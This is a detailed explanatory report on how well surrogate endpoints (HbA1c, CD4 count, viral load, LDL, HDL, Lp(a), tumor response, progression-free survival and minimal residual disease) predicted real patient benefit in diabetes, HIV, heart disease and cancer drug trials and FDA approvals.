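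The FDA lifted most of the restrictions on rosiglitazone (brand name Avandia) in November 2013, citing RECORD and the Duke review. It said the data "do not confirm the signal" of more heart attacks, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). By then few American doctors were prescribing the drug.

### ACCORD and the pursuit of lower HbA1c

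ACCORD tested how far to lower blood sugar and let doctors use many approved drugs, so its results cannot be explained by one bad drug, as rosiglitazone's could be. The trial enrolled 10,251 people in North America who had had type 2 diabetes for about ten years and were at high risk of heart disease. About a third had already had a cardiovascular event such as a heart attack. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6%, close to the level of someone without diabetes, in half of the patients and for 7.0% to 7.9% in the rest.

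The intensive group reached 6.4%, compared with 7.5% in the standard group. But 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, roughly one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively, and the investigators stopped intensive treatment after about three and a half years. A follow-up study, *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, found no lasting difference in deaths from all causes, although cardiovascular deaths remained 20% more common in the intensive group.

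Nobody has firmly established why these patients died. One possible cause is hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which was severe enough to need treatment in 16.2% of the intensive group and 5.1% of the standard group. The intensive group also took more drugs, including more of rosiglitazone's class. But an ACCORD investigator concluded in a commentary published by MDedge that neither hypoglycemia shortly before death nor any particular drug clearly explained the extra deaths.

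The harm in ACCORD may have come from the treatment needed to force HbA1c down in people with long-standing disease, rather than from the low HbA1c itself. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with ADVANCE, a trial of similar size whose intensive group also reached 6.4%. Slightly fewer patients died in that group than in ADVANCE's standard group, though the difference could be due to chance. ADVANCE patients had started at 7.2% and ACCORD patients at 8.1%, so ACCORD's doctors had to lower HbA1c much further. Severe hypoglycemia was also much rarer in ADVANCE.

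HbA1c may predict benefit when doctors bring a very high value down to a moderate one, but not when they push a moderate value lower. This would be a different kind of failure from an unexpected side effect of one drug. A later meta-analysis of randomized trials, *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?*, found that it was not. One possible explanation in the paper is that patients in the older trials had higher HbA1c and fewer of them took statins or other drugs that protect the heart, so better diabetes treatment could prevent more harm.

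### The 2008 rule and its surprises

In December 2008, the FDA told companies to show that new drugs for type 2 diabetes did not cause an unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk. *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes* (Ghosal and Sinha, 2015) describes the requirements. An independent committee had to judge cardiovascular events during development, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio eventually had to fall below 1.3, which meant ruling out an increase of 30% or more. Few heart attacks occur in ordinary diabetes trials, so most companies had to run a large separate trial in patients at high risk.

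The first results were for gliptins, pills that raise the body's insulin response after meals. The drugs met the limit in all three trials, but no trial showed that they prevented heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths.

| Drug (trial) | Main cardiovascular outcome: hazard ratio | Upper limit of interval | Hospitalization for heart failure: hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin (SAVOR) | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.27 (1.07–1.51) |
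| Alogliptin (EXAMINE) | 0.96 | 1.16 | 1.07 (0.79–1.46) |
| Sitagliptin (TECOS) | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.00 (0.83–1.20) |

Saxagliptin passed even though it increased hospitalizations for heart failure by 27%, because heart failure was not part of the main outcome. Rosiglitazone might have passed too, since the upper confidence limit for RECORD's main outcome was 1.16. These trials are weak evidence about whether lowering HbA1c itself protects the heart, because the investigators tried to keep blood sugar similar in both groups by adjusting other drugs. The difference in HbA1c was only about 0.3 percentage points in the two trials for which Ghosal and Sinha give a figure.

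SGLT2 inhibitors are drugs that make the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine. The manufacturer of one only needed to show that it was safe, but a 2015 trial unexpectedly found that it also helped with heart failure, according to AJMC. Companies then ran trials in patients with heart failure, and the first reported a benefit in 2019. Later trials found that the drugs also slow kidney disease. They help people without diabetes too, so lower blood sugar can't be the main reason for these benefits.

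Several GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone, also prevent heart attacks and strokes. One of them, dulaglutide, is now the standard that newer drugs must match. Smith (2026), in *FDA Approves Mounjaro to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk in Type 2 Diabetes*, reports that in August 2026 the FDA approved tirzepatide for preventing cardiovascular events. In a trial of 13,299 people, those on tirzepatide had 8% fewer such events than those on dulaglutide. This was enough to show that tirzepatide was about as good as dulaglutide, but not that it was better.

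HbA1c measurements therefore did not reveal the risk of heart failure with rosiglitazone or saxagliptin, and they gave doctors no reason to prefer an SGLT2 inhibitor to a gliptin for a patient with heart failure. Researchers discovered the benefits of SGLT2 inhibitors only because FDA had demanded proof of safety.

### What replaced the rule

FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020. The draft that replaced it, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), explains that none of the completed trials found more heart attacks or other events caused by blocked arteries, and some found fewer cardiovascular events. Companies no longer have to rule out a fixed level of risk for every drug. The draft instead recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug in late-stage trials, including at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease and 500 with moderate or severe kidney disease.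 It was still a draft in May 2026.

The new approach is less expensive and includes more of the patients who will take the drugs, but it is less likely to detect a moderate increase in heart attacks. RECORD followed patients on rosiglitazone for about 12,000 patient-years, three times the new minimum, and could not establish whether the drug increased heart attacks. FDA can still ask for a larger trial if a warning sign appears during development, but one may not appear in a small program.

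Doctors now rely less on HbA1c alone. The American Diabetes Association's treatment standards make protecting the heart and kidneys a goal alongside controlling blood sugar (Tech Times, *GLP-1 Drugs 2026*, 2026). But HbA1c is still enough for approval. In September 2026, the FDA approved a once-weekly insulin because it controlled HbA1c about as well as daily insulin (Campbell, *Weekly Insulin Efsitora Alfa (Onswik) Gains FDA approval for Type 2 Diabetes*, 2026). In December, it approved a higher dose of semaglutide pills, which had lowered HbA1c by 0.27 percentage points more than the previous top dose (Campbell, *FDA Approves Oral Semaglutide 25 mg (Ozempic pill) for Type 2 Diabetes*, 2026).

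## Cholesterol and HIV: surrogates that held and surrogates that did not

Two surrogates have a better record than HbA1c. Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, predicts whether HIV drugs will keep patients well, and LDL cholesterol predicts whether most cholesterol drugs will prevent heart attacks. CD4 cell counts in HIV, and HDL cholesterol and lipoprotein(a) in heart disease, seemed about as promising but turned out to be much less reliable.

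### CD4 counts and the Concorde trial

HIV infects and kills CD4 cells, white blood cells that coordinate the immune response. A healthy adult usually has 500 to 1,500 of them per microliter of blood. When the count falls below about 200, infections that a healthy person would hardly notice can be fatal.

FDA approved the first HIV drug, zidovudine (AZT), in 1987 because it kept people alive. In a trial of 282 patients with advanced disease, 19 died on placebo and 1 on AZT. After that, few doctors would give such patients a placebo, and patients needed new drugs sooner than trials that counted deaths could deliver results. FDA approved the next two drugs, didanosine in 1991 and zalcitabine in 1992, largely because they raised CD4 counts. The case for this surrogate was strong, since low counts predicted AIDS and death, and HIV did much of its damage through the loss of CD4 cells.

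Concorde, a trial in Britain, Ireland and France, tested whether zidovudine helps people who have HIV but no symptoms. Investigators randomly assigned 1,749 people to start the drug at once or to take a placebo until they became ill or, in many cases, until their CD4 count fell too low. After three months the median count had risen by 20 in the immediate group and fallen by 9 in the deferred group, and the gap stayed about this size. But after three years 92% of the immediate group and 94% of the deferred group were alive, and 18% of each group had developed AIDS or died.

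Concorde compared early zidovudine with deferred zidovudine, and early treatment raised CD4 counts but did not extend survival. The likely reason is that zidovudine alone only partly suppresses HIV, which mutates fast enough to become resistant. A gain of 30 cells is also small for someone who has several hundred. The trial did not show that zidovudine was useless, because nearly half of the deferred group eventually took it. When the investigators published the full results in 1994, they warned against the uncritical use of CD4 counts to judge long-term treatment.

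Two later trials tested the CD4 count more directly by using interleukin-2, an immune hormone that makes CD4 cells multiply but does not attack the virus. In ESPRIT, which enrolled about 4,100 people already on HIV drugs, adding interleukin-2 raised the average count by about 160 cells, several times the gain in Concorde. The hazard ratio for serious infections and other AIDS-related disease or death was 0.94 (0.75–1.16). SILCAAT, a smaller trial in people with lower counts, had a similar result. Perhaps the extra cells did not work properly, or interleukin-2 did harm that canceled out their benefit. Either way, a drug could raise the count substantially without helping patients.

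### Viral load

In the mid-1990s laboratories began to measure viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in blood. For *Prognosis in HIV-1 Infection Predicted by the Quantity of Virus in Plasma* (1996), Mellors and colleagues tested stored samples from 180 infected men. Within five years, 62% of the quarter with the highest viral loads developed AIDS, compared with 8% of the quarter with the lowest. Viral load predicted the men's outcomes better than their CD4 counts did.

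Extra heartbeats had also predicted death, so this evidence was not enough. Trials of drug combinations provided the decisive evidence. In one of them, ACTG 320, 1,156 patients received either two older drugs or the same two plus indinavir, which blocks an enzyme that HIV needs to mature. The three-drug combination suppressed the virus much further, and 6% of the patients on it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on two drugs. FDA scientists and companies then pooled data from many HIV trials and found that larger and longer-lasting reductions in viral load were associated with less disease across different types of drug. In 1997 FDA's advisers agreed that the agency could grant traditional approval based on viral load.

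Viral load works well as a surrogate because HIV causes the disease and the test measures HIV itself. Almost all the harm of the infection depends on the virus continuing to multiply, so a drug is unlikely to keep viral load down for years without protecting the patient. The test also detects drug resistance, which is probably why early zidovudine treatment stopped working. When the virus becomes resistant, viral load rises again, often well before the CD4 count falls or the patient feels ill. Because viral load can rise again, companies must show that the virus stays undetectable, usually for 48 weeks.

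Doctors still use CD4 counts to judge how vulnerable a patient is to other infections, and a rising count is a good sign in patients whose virus is under control. But the count is a consequence of HIV infection, and a drug can raise it without doing much about the virus.

### LDL cholesterol

LDL particles carry cholesterol through the blood and can lodge in artery walls, where they help form fatty deposits called plaques. When a plaque bursts, the clot that forms over it can block the artery and cause a heart attack or stroke.

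Some of the best evidence that LDL causes heart disease comes from genetics. People with familial hypercholesterolemia, who inherit very high LDL, often have heart attacks in middle age or earlier. Other people inherit a faulty copy of PCSK9, a gene whose protein reduces the liver's ability to remove LDL from the blood. *Sequence Variations in PCSK9, Low LDL, and Protection against Coronary Heart Disease* (Cohen et al., 2006) found that Black Americans with such a copy had 28% lower LDL and 88% less coronary heart disease. Because chance decides which copy of a gene a child inherits, comparing people with and without a variant resembles a randomized trial that starts at conception. This method, called Mendelian randomization, can mislead if the variant affects the disease in some other way. It also measures the effect of a lifetime of lower LDL, which may be larger than the effect of a pill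 started at 60.

Drug trials supplied the rest of the evidence. In 1994, a Scandinavian trial of 4,444 heart patients with high cholesterol found that 8% of patients on simvastatin, a statin, died, compared with 12% on a placebo. By 2010, statin researchers had pooled 26 trials with about 170,000 people and found that each reduction of 1 millimole per liter in LDL, about 38 mg/dL, cut major cardiovascular events by 22%. Twice the reduction would cut them by about 39%, because the second 22% applies to the risk that remains after the first.

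Statins also have other effects, such as reducing inflammation, so some doctors suspected that the benefit had little to do with LDL. Trials of two other kinds of drug helped to settle the question. Ezetimibe, which blocks the absorption of cholesterol in the gut, went on sale in 2002 because it lowered LDL, but the results of its outcome trial, IMPROVE-IT, did not come until 2014. In that trial of 18,144 patients, adding ezetimibe to a statin reduced cardiovascular events by 6% (hazard ratio 0.94, 0.89–0.99). The other drugs, antibodies that block PCSK9, imitate the inherited variant. In the FOURIER trial, the antibody evolocumab lowered median LDL from 92 to 30 mg/dL and reduced cardiovascular events by 15% in about two years.

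The statin rule predicts larger benefits than these, with about 10% fewer events in IMPROVE-IT and about 30% fewer in FOURIER. One reason for the gap is probably time, since plaque builds up over decades and the statin trials also found less benefit in the first year than later. A longer trial of evolocumab, VESALIUS-CV, fits this explanation. It enrolled 12,257 patients with atherosclerosis or diabetes who had never had a heart attack or stroke, according to the American College of Cardiology's *VESALIUS-CV* (2025). *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke* reports that after a median of 4.6 years the drug reduced coronary deaths, heart attacks and ischemic strokes by 25% (hazard ratio 0.75, 0.65–0.86). The estimated five-year risk was 6.2% on evolocumab and 8.0% on the placebo. LDL has reliably predicted whether these drugs help, but has predicted the size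 of the benefit less accurately.

The newest result is for inclisiran, a twice-yearly injection that stops the liver from making PCSK9. FDA approved it in 2021 because it lowered LDL. In November 2026 its manufacturer, Novartis, announced that the drug had reduced major cardiovascular events in ORION-4, a 16,124-patient trial (HCPLive, *Inclisiran Reduces Cardiovascular Events in ORION-4 Outcomes Trial*, 2026). Novartis is withholding the size of the benefit and the detailed safety data until it publishes the trial in 2027 (Steinzor, *Twice Yearly Inclisiran Cuts MACE Risk in First siRNA Outcomes Trial*, 2026).

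The FDA still approves drugs on LDL alone. In July 2026 it approved enlicitide, the first pill that blocks PCSK9, after trials in which it lowered LDL by 56% and 59% compared with a placebo (Steinzor, *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years*, 2026). Its outcome trial had not yet reported results. In an interview, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials* (Campbell, 2026), the cardiologist Kausik Ray defends relying on LDL here, arguing that lowering it through five different pathways has prevented cardiovascular events and that enlicitide acts on one of them. This is a good reason to expect a benefit but a weaker reason to rule out unexpected harms, because enlicitide is a new molecule and may have effects that the PCSK9 antibodies do not.

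### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

Pfizer's drug torcetrapib also lowered LDL, but it killed people. It was designed mainly to raise HDL cholesterol, because HDL particles can carry cholesterol away from artery walls and people with more HDL have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib blocked CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into particles such as LDL.

In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk took a statin, and half of them also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. By the statin rule, the fall in LDL alone should have prevented roughly one cardiovascular event in eight. But events were 25% more common on torcetrapib (hazard ratio 1.25, 1.09–1.44), and 93 patients taking it died, compared with 59 on the statin alone (hazard ratio 1.58, 1.14–2.19). That is about one extra death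 for every 220 patients in a year and a half. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 and abandoned the drug.

Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mmHg. It also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. Later experiments found that the drug raised blood pressure even in mice, which have no CETP, so the molecule did this by some means other than blocking CETP. Pfizer knew about the rise in blood pressure before ILLUMINATE began but judged that the improvement in cholesterol would outweigh it. Blood pressure may not fully explain the extra deaths, some of which were from cancer and infection.

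Torcetrapib's toxicity left open whether raising HDL would help if a safer drug did it. Three other companies tested their own CETP blockers.

| Drug (trial) | Patients | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Main outcome: relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib (ILLUMINATE) | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib (dal-OUTCOMES) | 15,871 | +31% to 40% | Little change | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
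| Evacetrapib (ACCELERATE) | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Anacetrapib (REVEAL) | 30,449 | +104% | −17% or −41%, depending on the test | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

Dalcetrapib comes closest to testing the effect of HDL alone, and it had no effect on events. Anacetrapib prevented about as many events as its reduction in LDL and similar particles would predict, so there is no sign that doubling HDL helped. Evacetrapib's result is harder to explain. Its trial, ACCELERATE, lasted only about two years. Evacetrapib may also have lowered LDL by less than it seemed, since a common LDL test greatly exaggerated anacetrapib's effect in REVEAL.

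Niacin, a B vitamin that raises HDL at high doses, failed as well. In AIM-HIGH, a trial with 3,414 patients, adding it to a statin brought no benefit. In HPS2-THRIVE, a trial with 25,673 patients, those given niacin and an anti-flushing drug had 4% fewer major vascular events, a difference that chance could explain. They also had more diabetes, bleeding and infections. FDA had approved extended-release niacin for use with statins but withdrew that approval in 2016.

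Genetic studies later supported the same conclusion, but Pfizer had already spent the money. Voight and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, studied a variant that raises HDL without much effect on other blood fats. Given the usual correlation between HDL and heart attacks, carriers should have had 13% fewer, but they had about as many as everyone else. Low HDL often accompanies obesity, diabetes and high triglycerides, which probably explains much of why it predicts heart disease.

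CETP blockers have since returned as LDL drugs. Buzby (2025), in *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL*, reports a cardiologist's argument for using them in high-risk patients who can't reach their LDL goals. The leading candidate, obicetrapib, lowers LDL by about a third, and its outcome trial, PREVAIL, will test whether this reduces cardiovascular events.

### Lipoprotein(a)

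Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein attached. A person's level is mostly inherited, and about a fifth of people have a high level. Unlike HDL, Lp(a) had strong genetic support as a cause of heart disease, because people who inherit variants that raise it have more heart attacks. Until recently, no drug could lower it far enough to test whether that would help.

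Novartis developed pelacarsen, a monthly injection that stops the liver from making the extra protein. Its trial, Lp(a)HORIZON, enrolled 8,350 people with high Lp(a) who had already had a heart attack or stroke or had diseased leg arteries. Steven Nissen, one of the two researchers who had warned about rosiglitazone, presented the results in November 2026. According to *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026), Lp(a) fell by 78% on the drug and 3% on the placebo. Over a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of patients on pelacarsen and 12.1% of those on the placebo had a major cardiovascular event (hazard ratio 1.02, 0.90–1.15). Deaths did not differ either, and 19 patients on pelacarsen had a severe allergic reaction. Novartis has dropped the drug (CP24, *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors*, 2026).

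The result contradicts a forecast based on genetic data. Burgess and colleagues (2018) estimated that lowering Lp(a) by about 100 mg/dL would prevent as much coronary disease as lowering LDL by 38 mg/dL. Pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by roughly 75 mg/dL, which would imply about 17% fewer events, but the trial's confidence interval excludes any reduction of more than 10%. About a third of the pelacarsen group stopped the injections early, compared with 18% of the placebo group. Stopping early would have weakened a real benefit but probably not hidden it completely.

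NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) collects several cardiologists' explanations for the failure. Lp(a) may be only a marker of some other cause. Treatment may have to start before the arteries are badly diseased, last longer, or be limited to people with even higher levels. It may help only people whose other risks are poorly controlled, but most patients in the trial were taking strong statins and had low LDL. The marker explanation fits poorly with the genetic evidence. Timing is more plausible, since the genetic studies compare whole lifetimes. But statins prevent heart attacks within five years in people who already have heart disease, so if timing explains the failure, Lp(a) must cause damage differently from LDL. Ray draws the same conclusion and suggests that Lp(a) may make plaques less stable rather than larger.

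One failed drug can't show whether Lp(a) is a poor target or pelacarsen is a poor drug. Outcome trials of olpasiran, lepodisiran and muvalaplin, which lower Lp(a) by about 85% or more, are under way. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports the researchers' advice that everyone should have their Lp(a) measured. This advice is consistent with the trial's result, because a measurement can help a doctor estimate a patient's risk even if changing it does nothing. But a measurement works as a surrogate only if changing it changes patients' outcomes.

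### What the surrogates that held have in common

Viral load and LDL both measure something that causes the disease, and trials of several unrelated drugs found that lowering them helped patients. The variety of drugs matters more than the number of trials, because even a hundred statin trials could not have ruled out that statins work in some other way. Ezetimibe and the PCSK9 antibodies share little with statins except that they lower LDL, so it would be an odd coincidence if each had a separate benefit unrelated to LDL. Larger reductions also tended to bring larger benefits, which is hard to explain if the surrogate has no causal role.

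When Pfizer began ILLUMINATE, HDL had neither genetic support nor a successful drug. Lp(a) did have genetic support, and many cardiologists treated that as nearly enough to accept it as a surrogate. The failure of pelacarsen suggests that genetic evidence is more reliable for identifying causes than for predicting the effect of a few years of treatment.

Even a surrogate that passes all of these tests does not capture effects that a drug has through other pathways. Hormone therapy lowered LDL by 11% in HERS, a trial of 2,763 women with heart disease, but did not prevent heart attacks. In 1993 researchers gave fialuridine, a drug against hepatitis B, to 15 patients. The amount of virus in their blood fell sharply, but the drug poisoned their cells, and five patients died of liver failure or its complications.

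How much this matters depends on how much the patient stands to gain. Untreated HIV kills almost everyone it infects, so a drug that controls the virus can have serious side effects and still save many lives. In heart disease the benefit is much smaller, so side effects can more easily outweigh it. In the VESALIUS-CV trial, evolocumab prevented a heart attack, stroke or coronary death in about 18 of every 1,000 patients over five years. Torcetrapib caused four to five extra deaths per 1,000 patients in a year and a half, and at that rate it would have killed about 15 per 1,000 in five years.

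## Cancer drugs: tumor shrinkage and delayed progression

Heart disease trials use surrogates partly because few patients have a heart attack in any given year. Patients with advanced cancer die much sooner, so a trial can often count deaths within a few years. Yet the US approves most new cancer drugs based on tumor changes seen on scans. *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* (McIntyre, 2024) cites a review of 2020 in which 94% of cancer drug approvals used a surrogate. The most common surrogates are response rate and progression-free survival.

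### How scans become endpoints

Before treatment starts, a radiologist selects up to five tumors on a scan, no more than two in any organ, and adds up their diameters. Every couple of months, the radiologist measures the same tumors on a new scan. Under the standard rules, known as RECIST, the patient has responded if the total falls by at least 30%. The cancer has progressed if the total rises at least 20% above its lowest point or a new tumor appears. A round tumor whose diameter shrinks by 30% loses about two-thirds of its volume, and one whose diameter grows by 20% gains about 70%.

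*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) defines response rate as the share of patients whose tumors shrink by at least 30%. Tumors rarely shrink that much on their own, so a high response rate is good evidence that a drug acts against the cancer, even in a trial with no comparison group. But the rate doesn't measure how long the shrinkage lasts, and it doesn't count patients whose tumors stop growing without shrinking.

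Progression-free survival is the time from entering a trial until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Judging a drug's effect on it requires a comparison group, because some cancers grow slowly without treatment. Most patients' cancers progress well before they die, so a trial can measure progression-free survival sooner than overall survival, the time until death from any cause. Delaying progression is valuable in itself when progression would bring new pain or harsher chemotherapy. But progression can also be a few millimeters of growth on a scan that the patient would never have noticed.

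Both measures depend on judgment. At a meeting described in Friends of Cancer Research's *Meeting Recap*, the radiologist Larry Schwartz pointed out that the choice of tumors to measure affects the result and that diameters can be misleading. Some immune therapies make tumors look larger before they shrink, and a treated stomach or bowel tumor may change inside while staying the same size. Doctors who know which patients are taking the new drug may also interpret an unclear scan in its favor. In large trials, independent radiologists therefore often read the scans without knowing which treatment each patient received.

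Independent readers can't correct for late or missing scans. The recorded date of progression is usually the date of the scan that revealed it, so patients who come in late for scans seem to progress later. Patients who quit because of side effects may have no further scans at all. The usual analysis assumes they would have done as well as those who stayed, which is doubtful if the sickest patients are the ones who quit.

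### Why survival may not follow

A drug's effect on progression can be a poor guide to its effect on survival, and it can mislead in either direction.

| Drug (trial) | Cancer | Progression or death: hazard ratio | Death: hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pembrolizumab (KEYNOTE-045) | Bladder | 0.98 | 0.73 (0.59–0.91) |
| Ivonescimab (HARMONi) | Lung | 0.52 | 0.79 (0.62–1.01) |
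| Bevacizumab (three trials pooled) | Breast | 0.64 | 0.97 (0.86–1.08) |
| Venetoclax (BELLINI, later follow-up) | Myeloma | 0.58 | 1.19 (0.80–1.77) |

Pembrolizumab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumors, extended the lives of patients with bladder cancer without delaying progression overall. It did little for most patients but kept a minority alive for a long time. A regulator looking only at progression-free survival would have rejected a useful drug.

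The opposite pattern, delayed progression with no gain in survival, has several possible causes, including toxicity. Progression-free survival counts both progressions and deaths, but progressions usually outnumber deaths, so a drug that prevents many progressions can improve the measure even if it causes some deaths. The measure also doesn't capture what happens after progression, including whether the drug has left patients too weak for their next treatment.

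Another cause is that many trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses. If it works for them too, both groups may live about equally long even though the drug is very effective. This happened with imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukemia. In its main trial, about two-thirds of the patients assigned to older drugs later switched to imatinib. After ten years, 83% of those who started on imatinib were alive, compared with 79% of those who started on the older drugs.

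Effective later treatments can also make a survival benefit harder to detect. Suppose a drug delays progression by three months and patients live three months longer as a result. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial needs roughly 300 deaths if patients would otherwise have lived 8 months, but about 3,500 if other treatments already keep them alive for 30 months.

A trial that finds no survival gain may therefore have tested a useless drug, a harmful one, or a good one whose benefit it could not detect. Companies tend to favor the last explanation. The same ambiguity arose when Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that works with drug companies and regulators, pooled more than 20 trials that measured tumor DNA in the blood. Patients whose tumor DNA fell lived longer, but a drug's effect on tumor DNA was only weakly related to its effect on survival. The group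 largely blames switching, which may be right, but a poor surrogate would produce the same result.

### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Bevacizumab (brand name Avastin) blocks VEGF, a protein that tumors use to attract new blood vessels. It lengthened life in trials in colon and lung cancer. The E2100 trial tested it in breast cancer that had spread, randomly assigning 722 patients to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, alone or with bevacizumab. Bevacizumab doubled median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with it and 25.2 without, a difference that chance could explain.

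FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval in December 2007, but the agency granted accelerated approval in February 2008. Two more trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, then tested bevacizumab with other chemotherapy drugs. FDA estimated that bevacizumab delayed progression by only about one to three months, depending on the chemotherapy, and neither trial showed that patients lived longer. When researchers pooled these trials with E2100, median survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 26.4 months without it.

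Switching can't explain the result in E2100, because patients in the comparison group were not offered bevacizumab after progression. It could have affected the results of the two later trials, where they were. A small survival benefit is also possible, since the confidence interval for the pooled trials extends to a 14% lower death rate. But bevacizumab caused severe high blood pressure, bleeding, heart failure and holes in the bowel, and the FDA found no evidence that patients felt better on it. Any survival benefit was too small to detect in more than two thousand patients, so it was a weak reason to accept those risks.

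In July 2010 the advisers voted 12 to 1 to remove the breast cancer use from the label. FDA proposed the removal that December, and the manufacturer, Genentech, appealed. At a two-day hearing in June 2011, patients testified that the drug was keeping them alive. Some may have been right, but a patient who does well on a drug cannot know how she would have done without it. The hearing panel voted unanimously against Genentech, and FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, withdrew the breast cancer approval in November 2011. Bevacizumab stayed on the market for other cancers.

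Genentech had argued that bevacizumab worked better with paclitaxel than with the chemotherapy in the later trials, and had offered to run another trial to prove it. European regulators kept the paclitaxel combination on the market. The new trial, MERiDiAN, found a gain of 2.2 months in median progression-free survival, much less than the 5.9 months in E2100. E2100 had no placebo, so doctors knew who was taking bevacizumab, which may have influenced their decisions. Chance probably also contributed, because a drug is more likely to win approval on its most impressive trial, and unusually impressive results tend to shrink in repeat trials.

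### Venetoclax and the BELLINI trial

Bevacizumab delayed progression but did not measurably lengthen life. Venetoclax appeared to shorten life in patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the antibody-making cells in bone marrow. The drug blocks BCL-2, a protein that helps cancer cells survive, and doctors already used it against leukemia. The BELLINI trial tested it in 291 patients whose myeloma had returned or stopped responding to treatment. All took two standard drugs, and investigators randomly assigned two-thirds to add venetoclax and the rest to add a placebo.

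In a myeloma trial, the response rate was 82% with venetoclax and 68% with placebo, and median progression-free survival was 22.4 months compared with 11.5. But in March 2019 FDA warned doctors that 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax (21%) had died, compared with 11 of the 97 on placebo (11%). The hazard ratio for death was 2.03 (1.04–3.95). FDA stopped other myeloma trials of the drug from enrolling new patients. Infections caused several of the early deaths, which suggests that venetoclax weakened some patients' defenses against infection even as it controlled their cancer.

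The difference shrank with time. McIntyre gives a later hazard ratio for death of 1.19, which is compatible with some harm, no effect or a modest benefit, so BELLINI doesn't prove that venetoclax shortens life in the long run. The trial shows that a drug can roughly double the time before myeloma progresses without any sign of a survival benefit, and that patients may run a higher risk of dying in the meantime.

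Venetoclax may still help some myeloma patients. In a minority, the cancer cells carry a genetic change called t(11;14) and depend more heavily on BCL-2. These patients seemed to do well on venetoclax in BELLINI. A later trial, CANOVA, enrolled only patients with this change, but venetoclax did not delay progression significantly more than the comparison treatment.

The FDA halted two myeloma trials that added pembrolizumab to standard drugs after more patients given pembrolizumab died, with hazard ratios for death of 1.61 and 2.06. According to McIntyre, progression-free survival at that point was neither better nor worse with pembrolizumab, so monitoring progression alone would have missed the danger.

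### Minimal residual disease

As myeloma treatment has improved, even progression-free survival has become slow to measure. McIntyre cites some estimates that median survival is eight to ten years. Companies and doctors have therefore looked for an earlier signal in minimal residual disease (MRD), the cancer that remains when ordinary tests no longer find any. A laboratory searches a bone marrow sample for myeloma cells and can typically detect one among 100,000 normal cells. If it finds none, doctors call the patient MRD-negative.

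In April 2024, the FDA asked its advisers whether a negative test for minimal residual disease (MRD) could support approval. They considered two meta-analyses, one from the University of Miami with 4,907 patients and one from an international group, i2TEAMM, with 12,926. Both found that MRD-negative patients went longer without progression and lived longer. But treatments that made more patients MRD-negative did not reliably lengthen survival. The FDA's own analysis found a weak relationship between a treatment's effect on MRD and its effect on progression-free survival, and found no relationship with its effect on overall survival.

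The advisers voted in favor anyway, and FDA has since accepted minimal residual disease as a basis for accelerated approval in myeloma. The measure is partly a surrogate for progression-free survival, and McIntyre is skeptical, noting that progression-free survival is itself an imperfect surrogate. In one analysis of myeloma trials from 2005 to 2019, effects on progression-free survival accounted for only 43% of the variation in effects on overall survival.

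Clearing myeloma cells may still do good despite the weak relationship. Few patients die in trials of newly diagnosed myeloma, and those who relapse have many other treatments, so a real effect on survival would be hard to see. BELLINI is more worrying, because the new endpoint would also have favored venetoclax. In that trial, 13% of patients on the drug became MRD-negative, compared with 1% on the placebo.

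FDA's guidance on cancer trials offers some protection. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the agency prefers randomized trials to trials without a comparison group and allows one randomized trial to support both stages of approval. A company can report minimal residual disease early and keep following the same patients for progression and death. Such follow-up would have revealed the extra deaths in BELLINI, though possibly only after venetoclax had gone on sale for myeloma.

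### What happened to the drugs approved early

In 2024 researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School published *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* in JAMA, a study of how many of these drugs had been shown to help patients live longer or better. Of 46 approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, all more than five years old, the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. The drug had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial for only 20 of the 46 (43%).

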